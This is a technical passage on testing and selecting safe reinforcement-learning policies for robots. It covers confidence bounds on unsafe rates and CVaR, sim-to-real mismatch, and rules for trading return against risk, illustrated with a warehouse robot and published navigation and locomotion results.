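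### Checking the results during the test

The bound assumes that the operator fixed n in advance. Suppose instead that the operator wants to finish early, so they check the count of unsafe episodes after 59, 93, 124, 153 and 181 episodes and stop as soon as it is low enough for that number of episodes. A policy with a true unsafe rate of exactly 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing any given check, but an 11.7% chance of passing at least one of the five. If the checks continued indefinitely at the same confidence level, the policy would be certain to pass eventually.

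The same thing happens when an operator adds episodes after a disappointing result. If A1 had 12 unsafe episodes in a planned test of 400, its bound would be 4.8% and it would pass. But extending the 200-episode test to 400 because A1 narrowly failed gives it a second chance to pass, so the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

Anytime-valid inference repairs this with bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. For unsafe episodes, a simple version works like a bet against the claim that p is 5% or more:

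1. Before the test, choose a lower rate that a good policy might have, say 1%, and start with a score of 1.
2. After each safe episode, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, which is about 1.042.
3. After each unsafe episode, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, which is 0.2.
4. Accept the policy if the score ever reaches 20.

If p is exactly 5%, the multiplier averages 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, and if p is higher, the average is below 1. The score of an over-budget policy therefore does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. Because this limit covers the whole run of episodes, the operator can check the score after each one and stop at any time.

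The test is somewhat longer. A policy with no unsafe episodes needs 73 episodes instead of 59, and each unsafe episode has to be offset by about 39 more safe ones. The extra length seems worthwhile for physical robots, where episodes are expensive and engineers will look at the results anyway.

Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, is extending this approach to the harder problem of estimating one policy's value from data that another policy collected. In his example, a player has records of a friend's games and wants to know whether a different strategy would do better. If the confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, the player would naturally collect more games and check again, but this repeated checking invalidates ordinary intervals. In his simulation, the ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes. A confidence sequence, the anytime-valid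 counterpart of an interval, kept the chance of ever missing it within the chosen error rate.

Bongers's sequences are asymptotic, so their guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples. He chose them because exact sequences often need restrictive assumptions in general reinforcement learning. In a direct test for rare unsafe events, large-sample approximations are least reliable, so the exact score above is the better choice.

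### Why CVaR needs more episodes than a mean

An estimate of mean cost uses every test episode, but an estimate of CVaR averages only the worst ones. With 100 episodes, the worst 10% is ten episodes. With 20 episodes, the worst 5% is a single episode, and there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 comes from the true worst 5%.

The usual estimate, which Tetteh and Fleming use, is the average of those ten costs. The earlier policy, which has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, has a true CVaR of 100. If a test contains seven costly episodes, the estimate is 70. If it contains thirteen, the estimate is still 100, because only ten count. The estimate for this policy is therefore never too high, and it averages about 88. The sample mean is unbiased. Sample CVaR also tends to be too low for other cost distributions, so a gate that compares it directly with the budget is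 biased towards passing policies.

Training on CVaR suffers from the same shortage. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) note that the training signal from sampled high-cost episodes can become noisier in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst episodes. They replace this signal with a penalty for actions on which five separately trained cost predictors disagree. By their account, this penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee, so a policy trained with it still needs testing.

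#### Bounds without assumptions about the cost distribution

Vincent and colleagues give upper bounds for unsafe probability, value at risk, expected cost and CVaR. The bounds require no assumptions about the shape of the cost distribution or the complexity of the robot.

Value at risk is the cost that an episode stays at or below with a stated probability, say 90%. An upper bound on it is one of the n test costs, chosen by rank. The binomial distribution determines which rank to use, because it describes how many episodes fall below the true value at risk. With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, the bound on the 90% level is the fifth-highest cost. Bounding the 95% level with the same confidence takes at least 59 episodes, and with exactly 59 the bound is the highest cost.

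Expected cost and CVaR need one more piece of information, a maximum C_max that the episode cost can never exceed. Without it, a policy could have a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous cost, which would raise the mean without ever appearing in a test. At 95% confidence, the bounds use an allowance for sampling error of

g = √( ln(20) / (2n) ),

which is 0.122 for 100 episodes. The bound assumes that a fraction g of episodes have the maximum cost, and removes the same fraction from the cheap end of the sample. For CVaR over the worst fraction α, with C₍₁₎ to C₍ₙ₎ as the costs in ascending order, it is

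(1/α) × [ g·C_max + (k/n − g − 1 + α)·C₍ₖ₎ + (C₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + C₍ₙ₎)/n ],

where k is the smallest position that keeps the middle bracket from being negative. Setting α = 1 gives the bound on expected cost. If g is larger than α, the formula has nothing to work with and the bound defaults to C_max. At 95% confidence, CVaR over the worst 10% therefore needs at least 150 episodes, and over the worst 5% at least 600. The 100 episodes that Tetteh and Fleming run per policy are enough for an estimate but too few for this bound.

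Even above the minimum, the bounds can be very loose. In Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, an episode can cost at most 1,000 and the budget is 25. If a policy incurs no cost in the test, the bound on its mean cost is 1,000 × g, which takes 2,397 episodes to fall to 25. The bound on CVaR over the worst 10% takes about 240,000.

Most of this is due to the method. If none of n episodes had a cost, the Clopper–Pearson bound limits the probability of any cost to p_U. The mean is then at most 1,000 × p_U and the CVaR at most 1,000 × p_U/0.1, so 119 episodes suffice for the mean and 1,197 for CVaR. The tail still needs ten times as many episodes as the mean, rather than a hundred times. When costs are rare, bounding their probability first reduces the number of episodes needed. Vincent and colleagues found their mean and CVaR bounds somewhat loose with 100 episodes and their bounds on value at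 risk and failure probability quite tight, and used only the latter two in their later experiments.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies similar mathematics to the cost at each step instead of the episode total, for agents that observe only part of the state. Its bound on the CVaR of each step's cost holds for all steps at once and adds an error term proportional to (1/α) × √( ln(2T/η) / (2n) ), where α is the fraction of worst cases, n the number of episodes, T the number of steps and η the accepted error rate. T appears only inside a logarithm, so covering 1,000 steps at 95% confidence takes about 2.9 times as many episodes as covering one. The number of episodes depends more strongly on α, and halving α requires four times as many for the same error.

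### A bound for a policy nobody has run

All these bounds apply only to the policy that generated the episodes. Any further training produces a new policy, for which the operator has, strictly speaking, no evidence. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives a bound for the new policy from tests of the old one, provided that the two do not differ too much.

Their condition is that in every state, the new policy gives no action more than κ times the probability that the old one gave it. (For continuous actions, the condition applies to probability densities.) The probability of a particular episode is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each transition. Changing the policy affects only the action probabilities, and each of them grows by a factor of at most κ. An episode of T steps therefore becomes at most κ^T times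 as likely. Adding up all the unsafe episodes gives

p(new) ≤ κ^T × p(old).

To enforce the condition, the system replaces the new policy's proposed action distribution with the closest permitted one at every step. It does this during training and deployment, so the bound also covers the policies that act during training.

The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard, and failing at either counted as a violation. About 10,000 episodes with the original policy gave an upper bound of 0.9% on its violation probability, with 99.99999% confidence. The horizon was only 21 steps, because Cloete and colleagues had made each step ten times longer than the default and cut the time limit after training. With κ = 1.12, the bound on the new policy was about 10%, and successful episodes became 2.1% shorter on average. With κ = 1.25, the bound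 reached 100% and was therefore uninformative.

The policies were much safer than the formula guaranteed. Cloete and colleagues also tested the new policies directly for 1,000 episodes each, and the resulting upper bounds stayed near 2.5% for κ from 1 to 1.25. For a policy trained with the restriction in place, the upper bound was still 2.5% at κ = 100, and successful episodes were about 14% shorter than the original policy's. The formula is so pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which every step increases the probability of every unsafe episode by the full factor.

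The formula is useless for the warehouse robot. B1's upper bound is 2.3%, so to keep a modified version within 5% over 1,000 steps, κ could be at most 1.00076. No action could then become more than 0.08% more likely in any state. The method suits short tasks in which running an untested policy even once is unacceptable. Where a simulator or a supervised trial is available, a few hundred fresh episodes give a much better estimate.

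### Differences between the test and the real conditions

A bound from simulation applies only to the simulator and covers only the randomness that its designers included, which can be less than it appears. In the walking and swimming tasks of Vincent and colleagues, the simulated physics was deterministic and all the uncertainty came from the starting position. A warehouse simulator in which forklift drivers always brake would give a low, statistically valid bound on the unsafe probability in the simulator, but that bound would not apply to a real warehouse where drivers sometimes fail to brake.

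If the operator can establish that the real unsafe probability exceeds the simulated one by at most s, adding s to the bound preserves its stated confidence. B3's bound of 3.1% leaves room for a gap of 1.9 percentage points. Vincent and colleagues tested this correction on Ant by making its starting position more variable than in the simulated test. Whenever the failure probability rose by at most s, the corrected bound held at least as often as its stated confidence required.

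CVaR is much more sensitive to mismatch. The correction adds s to the allowance g, which treats an extra fraction s of episodes as having the maximum cost. If the maximum cost is 1,000 and CVaR averages the worst 10% of episodes, a mismatch of one percentage point can add 100 to the bound, four times the budget of 25.

Finding s is difficult. Vincent and colleagues suggest using past experience or comparing simulated and real episodes. For a single policy, the comparison achieves little, because enough real episodes to limit the gap between the simulated and real unsafe probabilities would also be enough to bound the real probability directly. The comparison is more useful if the operator measures the gap on one policy and has reason to think it is similar for others.

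Later papers apply the same idea in other settings. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the corrected bounds during operation to allow for errors in the robot's estimate of where things are. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bounds the CVaR of one cost distribution using samples from another. It also assigns the possible discrepancy to the highest cost, so it has the same sensitivity.

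#### Testing the average action

The policy itself can also cause a mismatch. Many training algorithms produce a policy that samples its actions from a distribution, which helps it explore. Researchers often turn this randomness off for testing and use the mean action. Tetteh and Fleming define policies as distributions over actions but test standard algorithms on navigation tasks with the mean action. Their results are valid for robots that will also use the mean action.

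Testing a policy with its mean actions can misestimate the risk if the deployed robot will sample its actions instead. Suppose the warehouse robot regularly drives through a narrow gap beside the forklift. The mean steering command takes it through the middle every time, and there are no contacts in 200 test episodes. If sampled steering causes a contact in one step out of 10,000, the deployed robot has an unsafe probability of 9.5% per 1,000-step episode. Sampling can also reduce the risk, for instance by freeing a robot that would otherwise stay stuck in the forklift's path, so the direction of the error is not known in advance.

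The bound in *SPoRt* covers a policy that samples its actions at random and keeps its probability ratio to the old policy within the permitted limit. The bound fails if the policy is switched to its mean action, because all the probability then falls on one action and, for continuous actions, the ratio becomes infinite. Testing the policy in the mode in which it will run, whether it samples actions or takes the mean, avoids this problem.

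## Rules for weighing reward against unsafe probability

Even if the warehouse operator knew the ten unsafe probabilities exactly, and they equalled the rates in the test, the operator would still have to choose a policy. B5 has the highest return, 116, and a contact in 17% of its episodes, while B2 has a return of 90 and a contact in 0.5%. Any way of choosing between them involves a judgement, stated or not, about how much a contact matters compared with deliveries.

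The table sets out four rules, with J for a policy's return and p for its unsafe probability.

| Rule | Formula | Judgement behind it | Choice among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | maximise J subject to p ≤ δ | Risk up to δ is acceptable, and no return justifies more | A5 |
| Penalty | maximise J − L × p | Avoiding one unsafe episode is worth L points of return | Depends on L |
| Safety first | minimise p, then maximise J among the policies that tie | No return justifies a risk that another policy avoids | B2 |
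| Frontier | list every non-dominated policy | A person should decide after seeing the options | None (eight remain) |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and risk and better on at least one.

### A fixed budget

With a budget of 5%, the operator discards B5 and chooses the policy with the highest return among the other nine. That policy is A5, with a return of 104 and an unsafe probability of exactly 5%.

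A budget's main attraction is that it is easy to audit. An inspector needs only the limit and the test result (or the upper confidence bound, if the rule uses one). A limit fixed before the test is also hard to negotiate upward. A manager who wants B5 has to ask openly for the limit to rise from 5% to 17%, whereas under a penalty rule the manager could get the same result by raising the estimated value of a delivery.

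According to Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ray and colleagues argue that once a system meets its safety threshold, further improvement makes it no safer. This is plausible for a limit on motor torque, below which nothing breaks, but much less so for contact with people, since a robot with a 0.1% unsafe probability touches fewer people than one with 4.9%.

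A 5% budget rule treats unsafe probabilities of 1% and 5% as equally acceptable, but rejects a policy at 5.1% whatever its return. Choosing A5 over B4 gains one delivery per episode and raises the unsafe probability from 1% to 5%. Over 1,000 episodes, the operator gets 1,000 more deliveries and 40 more unsafe episodes. An operator who follows the budget rule chooses A5 without considering whether 25 more deliveries justify each additional unsafe episode.

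### A price for each unsafe episode

The penalty rule asks that question directly. It subtracts L points for every unsafe episode, so a policy's score is J − L × p. Two policies score the same when

L = (J₁ − J₂) / (p₁ − p₂).

For B5 and A5 this is 12/0.12 = 100. Repeating the calculation for the other pairs gives the choice at every price:

| Penalty L | Price in deliveries | Choice |
|---|---|---|
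| Below 100 | Below 10 | B5 |
| 100 to 250 | 10 to 25 | A5 |
| 250 to 800 | 25 to 80 | B4 |
| Above 800 | Above 80 | B2 |

Raising L never leads to a choice with a higher unsafe probability, so the rule is predictable. The rule also accounts for every difference in risk, including those below 5%.

L is hard to set. Damaged goods and lost working time have market prices, but an injury does not, and people's estimates of its price will differ by large factors. The rule also puts no upper limit on the unsafe probability. At L = 150 the choice is A5, but if each delivery becomes twice as valuable and L stays the same, the break-even price between A5 and B5 doubles to 200 and the choice becomes B5. Some people would consider this correct, since the robot is now doing more good per contact. Anyone who thinks workers are entitled to a limit on their risk will want a risk budget as well.

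### Why no penalty selects A1 to A4

Eight of the ten policies are non-dominated. B2 dominates B1 because both have an unsafe probability of 0.5% and B2 has the higher return. B4 dominates B3 in the same way. However, the penalty rule only ever selects B2, B4, A5 or B5.

The reason is visible on a plot of return against unsafe probability, where A1, A2, A3 and A4 all lie below the straight line from B4 (1%, 94) to A5 (5%, 104). The line rises 2.5 points per percentage point of risk, so at 3% its height is 99, but A1 has a return of only 96. A2, A3 and A4 are below the line by 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 points.

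The penalty formula is linear, so any point on the line between B4 and A5 has a score between theirs. A1 has the same risk as the point directly above it on the line but a lower return, so it scores less than that point at any L. A1 therefore scores less than the higher-scoring of B4 and A5. The same argument applies to A2, A3 and A4.

The four policies that the penalty rule can select are the corners of the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses "convex hull" for the set of policies that maximize some positively weighted sum of the objectives. The budget rule is not limited to these four policies, so with a budget of 4% it selects A3.

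#### Randomising between policies

The operator can reach the points on the line by randomising. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, define a mixed policy as one that draws a policy at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Its expected values are the averages of the individual policies' values, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. A fair coin toss between B4 and A5 gives an unsafe probability of 3% and a return of 99, which dominates A1. Other mixtures of B4 and A5 dominate A2, A3 and A4, so if mixing is acceptable, the operator has no reason to use A1, A2, A3 or A4. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general result that no policy can dominate a mixture on the surface of the hull.

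Mixing policies does not change the choice at a 5% risk budget, because A5 is already on the hull. At a 4% budget, choosing A5 with probability 3/4 and B4 with probability 1/4 gives a return of 101.5, compared with 100 for A3.

Whether mixing is acceptable depends on who bears the risk. With a budget of 10%, the operator could run A5 in seven episodes out of twelve and B5 in the other five, for an average unsafe probability of 10% and a return of 109. People on the floor during a B5 episode would still face a 17% chance of a contact. If the operator drew the policy at random once per warehouse instead of once per episode, some warehouses would have B5 all year. A simple safeguard is to require every policy in the mixture to meet the budget separately.

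That safeguard is not enough for a CVaR limit, because the CVaR of a mixture of policies is not the average of their CVaRs. If one policy has a cost of 50 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and another always has a cost of 25, the worst 10% of episodes average 25 for each. In an equal mixture of the two, the worst 10% average 31.25, so the mixture exceeds a limit of 25 even though both policies meet it.

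#### Fixed weights in training

During training, the available policies include those that choose actions at random, which fill the gaps between the policies in a short list. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the values achievable with such policies form a convex polytope, so linear weights can reach every non-dominated policy. However, a weight may give many policies the same score. At L = 250, for example, B4, A5 and every mixture of the two tie, so the penalty alone can't select the mixture with 3% risk.

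Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of the same problem. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much as possible of the rest in a third place between them, which it must cross to change regions. Choosing between its two available moves with equal probability solves the task. No fixed set of rewards for the three places singles out this solution:

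- if one region has a higher reward than the other, the best policy never visits the other;
- if the regions have equal rewards, lower than the reward in the middle, the best policy spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the regions;
- if the regions have equal rewards, higher than the reward in the middle, staying in one region for ever is among the best policies, and the required time in the middle lowers the score;
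- if all three rewards are equal, every policy has the same score.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates, so that it moves to whichever region it has neglected. The long-run averages then provably meet the requirements, with a return close to the best possible, but this guarantee does not cover a single episode of fixed length.

### What a Lagrange multiplier measures

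An operator who needs a value for L has reason to be cautious about using λ, the weight on cost that the Lagrangian method adjusts during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation", but this is true only in the narrow sense that, if training finds the best solution, λ is the extra return from permitting one more unit of risk. Spoor and colleagues describe the same quantity as the local slope of the curve of best return against cost, and they find that the best value of λ depends heavily on the task.

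With mixing allowed, the multiplier for the ten policies can be read off the hull:

| Budget δ | Multiplier, in points per unsafe episode |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 800 |
| 3% | 250 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 0 |

The multiplier changes with the risk budget, even though a contact does the same harm in each case. At a budget of 20%, the multiplier is zero because B5, the policy with the highest return, already meets the budget. At exactly 5%, where the slope changes, any value from 100 to 250 is a valid multiplier.

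The multiplier also changes with the available technology, even when the harm to a worker hit by the robot stays the same. Suppose a better sensor makes an eleventh policy possible, with a return of 103 and an unsafe probability of 1%. With a 3% budget, the multiplier then falls from 250 to about 81, because the operator gains less by accepting more risk.

When no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier no longer measures the trade-off between reward and risk. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each starting state its own multiplier, which goes to infinity if the constraint cannot be satisfied from that state. Even in feasible problems, the last value from a training run may not equal the slope of the best achievable reward with respect to the limit. The basic update adds up past constraint violations, and the process can oscillate, according to *Deep Reinforcement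 Learning*.

A multiplier is still useful for checking whether a budget is right. At a 5% limit, tightening slightly gives up 250 points, or 25 deliveries, for each unsafe episode avoided. If the operator thinks avoiding a contact is worth more than 25 deliveries, 5% is too loose. But the operator has to base that judgement on sources outside the training run, such as injury records, the law and the people who work on the floor.

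### The lowest risk first

*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the safety-first rule into training. Its MaxSafe framework first minimises the probability of an unsafe event, then maximises return among the safest policies. The algorithm learns which actions to rule out in each state (an action mask) and gives unsafe actions such low values that the agent avoids them. It also replays the experiences most informative about danger more often, because unsafe events are rare in the training data. Fan and colleagues report near-maximal safety on driving and control tasks and the best trade-off between reward and safety.

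The rule needs neither a risk budget nor a penalty weight on unsafe probability. It suits tasks where the harm is severe and some policy can complete the task at almost no risk. Where every useful policy carries some risk, the rule can select a useless one. For example, if one candidate policy keeps the warehouse robot locked in its charging bay, the rule selects it because it causes no contacts, even though it makes no deliveries. The usual fix is to require a minimum return, but this brings back a trade-off that the rule was supposed to avoid.

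Using return only to break ties also gives it little influence. Two neural networks will almost never have exactly equal unsafe probabilities, so an operator who knew the true probabilities would hardly ever need to compare their returns. B1 and B2 tie only because each had one unsafe episode in 200. If B1 had made one fewer contact in the test, it would have won despite its lower return.

A tolerance makes the second step meaningful. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to care for others, describes earlier work by Wray and colleagues in which an agent pursues a lower-priority objective while allowing a stated loss in a higher-priority one. If the operator accepts up to half a percentage point more than the lowest risk, the rule selects B4, with a return of 94. A tolerance of 4.5 points selects A5. Safety first with a tolerance is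 therefore a budget rule with a limit set relative to the safest available policy. The limit becomes stricter when a safer policy is added and is looser when every candidate is dangerous.

A sufficiently large penalty leads to the same choice as safety first. Among the ten policies, anything above 800 is enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a general size for tasks where the episode ends on reaching a goal or an unsafe state:

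penalty = (R_max − R_min) × D / C,

unless this is smaller than the worst ordinary reward, in which case they use that. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, and D is the longest expected number of steps to the end of an episode. Their product limits how much return an agent could gain by taking a risk. C is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of ending safely. If this difference is tiny, only a huge penalty makes it matter.

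For the ten policies, the same calculation divides the range of returns, 28, by the smallest non-zero difference in risk, 0.005, and gives a penalty of 5,600. This is safe but seven times larger than necessary. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' four-state example, a penalty smaller than their formula gives was sometimes enough, although they claim that any smaller penalty fails. An oversized penalty does no harm when choosing from a finished list of policies, but they note that it slows learning during training. The formula contains only rewards, durations and probabilities, so the penalty, like a multiplier, does not measure harm.

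### Leaving the choice to a person

The frontier rule removes B1 and B3, which nobody could reasonably prefer, and presents the other eight. This helps because people often find it easier to compare actual options than to set a trade-off rate in advance. A safety committee may not know what L should be, but it can judge whether halving the unsafe probability is worth the four points lost by moving from B4 to B2.

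However, somebody still has to choose from the list, which includes B5. Every participant can see which policy each argument supports, so the choice is more open to pressure than one made under a fixed limit. Showing the committee only the frontier within the budget would remove B5 and leave seven policies. The committee could then focus on the differences between 0.5% and 5%, which have no effect under the budget rule. The operator should record who chose and why, because another committee could choose differently from the same list.

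### The same rules for single actions

An agent faces a similar choice at every step, between actions instead of policies. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) applies a budget rule to this choice by forbidding any action whose predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that a safe action always exists.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, drop this assumption. Their controller works from a short window of recent observations and actions. For each possible action it predicts ρ, the risk of a safety violation in the near future. Several networks also estimate the action's long-term value, and the controller combines their highest estimate Q⁺ and lowest estimate Q⁻ into a gated value:

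Q_gate = (1 − ρ) × Q⁺ + ρ × Q⁻.

It then discards every action with a risk above a threshold and takes the one with the highest gated value among the rest. If no action is left, it takes the one with the lowest risk. With invented numbers for the warehouse robot and a threshold of 0.25:

| Action | Risk ρ | Q⁺ | Q⁻ | Gated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.30 | 24 | 4 | 18.0 |
| Slow down | 0.10 | 16 | 10 | 15.4 |
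| Stop | 0.02 | 12 | 11 | 12.0 |

Driving on has the highest gated value, but its risk is above the threshold, so the robot slows down. If the forklift turns and the risks rise to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, no action qualifies and the robot stops.

The controller filters actions with a risk budget and uses the safety-first rule as a fallback. Training also penalizes risk by subtracting a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward. Risk affects the gated value only when the networks disagree on an action's value, because Q⁺ equals Q⁻ when they agree.

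Liu and colleagues tested the controller on simulated insulin dosing and on two navigation tasks. In the insulin task, they compared the predicted risk with a risk computed from the glucose response that followed. The predicted risk was above the threshold of 0.25 in 47.6% of steps. These predictions must be for actions the controller took, since only those have a glucose response to compare. The controller takes an action above the threshold only when every available action is above it. The fallback for that case therefore seems to have made nearly half of the decisions, and in such a system it deserves as much testing as the main rule.

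The navigation results show that the choice of rule can change which policy is selected. On SafetyPointGoal1, the normalised costs imply a limit of 25. Of the 11 methods compared, only PCPO had an average cost within that limit, at 5.67. A budget rule and a safety-first rule would both select PCPO, although its average reward was negative (−0.73). The gated controller had a reward of 5.39 and a cost of 36.93, almost one and a half times the limit. Liu and colleagues emphasise the ratio of reward to cost, on which their controller came first. Selecting by that ratio is another rule, with its own judgement about how to trade reward against cost. It sets no limit on cost, and the ratio becomes arbitrarily large for a policy that achieves very little at almost no cost.

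### When no policy qualifies

On the other navigation task, SafetyPointCircle1, none of the 11 methods met the limit, and the lowest average cost was about twice as high. The warehouse operator would also have no policy that met the budget after tightening it to 0.18% per episode to cover a whole shift.

The operator should decide before the test what to do if no policy meets the limit. Otherwise the easiest response is to raise the limit until one passes. An automatic fallback can also let through a policy that failed the test. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, when no penalty weight qualified in CarGoal, the fallback selected 0.3, the smallest weight tested. Favouring return in this way does little harm in a simulated comparison, but it is a poor default for a robot among people.

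There are three reasonable responses:

- **Keep the incumbent.** The operator continues with the current system, whether older software or people with trolleys. This is sensible if its risk is known and acceptable. If the incumbent has a contact in 2% of comparable episodes, though, rejecting B2 at 0.5% leaves workers at four times the risk for the sake of a limit that neither system meets. A temporary, recorded exception for B2 would be better.
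- **Use a fallback.** The robot could run more slowly, or only when nobody is on the floor. Either change alters the conditions, so the restricted system needs its own test. A separately trained backup policy, like the one that Goodall and Belardinelli use in their shield, is another option. The safer it is, the more actions the shield can allow.
- **Reject all the candidates.** The operator goes back to training, or concludes that the task is not yet suitable for a robot. This is the right response when the incumbent is acceptable and no restriction makes a candidate safe enough.

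A fallback may also be needed during an episode, when the robot is in a state from which it cannot avoid a violation. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that trains the robot to maximise reward without violations wherever that is possible. In other states, the method ignores reward and aims for the safest behaviour, which leads the robot back to states where it can stay safe.

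## How much return a lower risk costs in experiments

An operator who finds no acceptable policy has to decide whether the task is too dangerous or the training methods are too weak. Experiments that measure both return and risk can help, but they measure risk in different ways. The most detailed experiments, which Tetteh and Fleming report in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes. Other studies measure the unsafe probability itself, so the two kinds of results shouldn't be plotted together.

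### Navigation

Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and every test episode has a new layout. A policy has a safe tail if its CVaR over 100 test episodes is within the cost budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost. Three (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian) add the Lagrangian method to different training algorithms, while CPO and FOCOPS build the cost limit into each policy update.

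| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
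| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The CVaR values are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on mean cost, so reporting the mean would have been enough to identify them. Only CPO shows the problem in the paper's title. Its mean cost of 19 looks acceptable, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 139 and account for almost three quarters of the total cost.

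#### Four ways to tighten the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter methods on PointGoal1:

- **Feasibility gating.** A network predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the policy follows a rule like that of Ganai and colleagues and pursues return only in states that the network rates as safe. Other versions use the prediction to set a penalty.
- **Budget as state.** The policy observes the fraction of the cost budget that is left. The fraction starts at 1 and falls by c/25 at each step, where c is the cost of that step. Once it is below zero, a penalty replaces the reward at every step.
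- **Tail-driven Lagrangian.** The multiplier responds to the CVaR of the ten latest training episodes, or to their mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so the CVaR version follows a very noisy signal.
- **Quantile critic.** A network predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost of each action in each state. The policy pays a penalty for the average of the highest ones, so it can avoid an action that is usually harmless but occasionally very costly.

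Tetteh and Fleming ran the standard test on 17 of the resulting policies, including one trained without a constraint, and none had a safe tail. As each method penalised cost more strongly, return fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. In the methods with a multiplier, return stayed high only when the multiplier was close to zero, but then mean cost was far over budget. Nine more training runs on PointButton1, from the last two families, also ended with returns near zero and CVaR between 200 and 420.

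One explanation Tetteh and Fleming suggest is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so any penalty on cost also penalises doing the task. This could explain why return fell, but not why CVaR stayed high. A robot that never moved would also have a return of about zero, and unless episodes can begin inside a hazard, it would have no cost in PointGoal1, where the hazards stay in place. The most heavily constrained policies therefore seem to have done worse than a robot that never moved.

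In another study, Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of 5.67 for PCPO on PointGoal1, so the worst 10% of its episodes can average at most 56.7. If the two studies set up the task alike, PCPO had a much lower tail cost than any of the tightened methods, although its return was slightly negative. The 17 points therefore don't show the lowest tail cost possible on this task. It is still unknown whether any policy can have both a safe tail and a return near 25.

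### Locomotion

The results are very different for four simulated legged robots with a speed limit: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d.

Tetteh and Fleming's main method here is OQ-SAC, which they adapted from an earlier algorithm called ORAC. It works as follows:

1. Three networks estimate the future reward of an action. Three others each predict 16 quantiles of its future cost.
2. The policy learns to maximise the average reward estimate minus λ times the predicted tail cost, which is the average of the four highest quantiles. The multiplier λ is fixed in advance for each task.
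3. While collecting training data, the agent shifts each action slightly towards higher reward and lower cost. For this step it uses optimistic estimates, which give actions the benefit of the doubt where the networks disagree. Test episodes have no such shift.
4. A quarter of each training batch comes from the costliest 10% of stored steps, so that the networks see enough violations.

The table gives average returns, with CVaR in brackets. An asterisk means the policy from every training seed had a safe tail. WCSAC is an older method that assumes future cost is normally distributed and penalises the average of its upper tail.

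| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 (0)* | 3,255 (597) | 3,146 (581) | 2,756 (0)* |
| Hopper | 877 (1.0)* | 1,164 (97) | 517 (18) | 1,016 (180) |
| Ant | 2,656 (0.9)* | 2,909 (6.1)* | 171 (15) | −683 (4.5)* |
| Walker2d | 1,617 (10.7) | 1,273 (6.8)* | 551 (54) | 481 (34) |

Each result comes from three seeds, except OQ-SAC's on Walker2d, which comes from five. That result has no asterisk because of the one policy at 28.3.

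On HalfCheetah, a safe tail reduced return only slightly. OQ-SAC's return of 2,868 is 9% below PPO-Lagrangian's and 12% below SAC-Lagrangian's, although SAC-Lagrangian's returns varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 2,757) that its average is not very informative. OQ-SAC also had half as much training on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried seven values of λ on HalfCheetah, and several gave a safe tail with a return near 2,900. On Ant, there was no visible loss of return, because SAC-Lagrangian had both the highest return and a safe tail.

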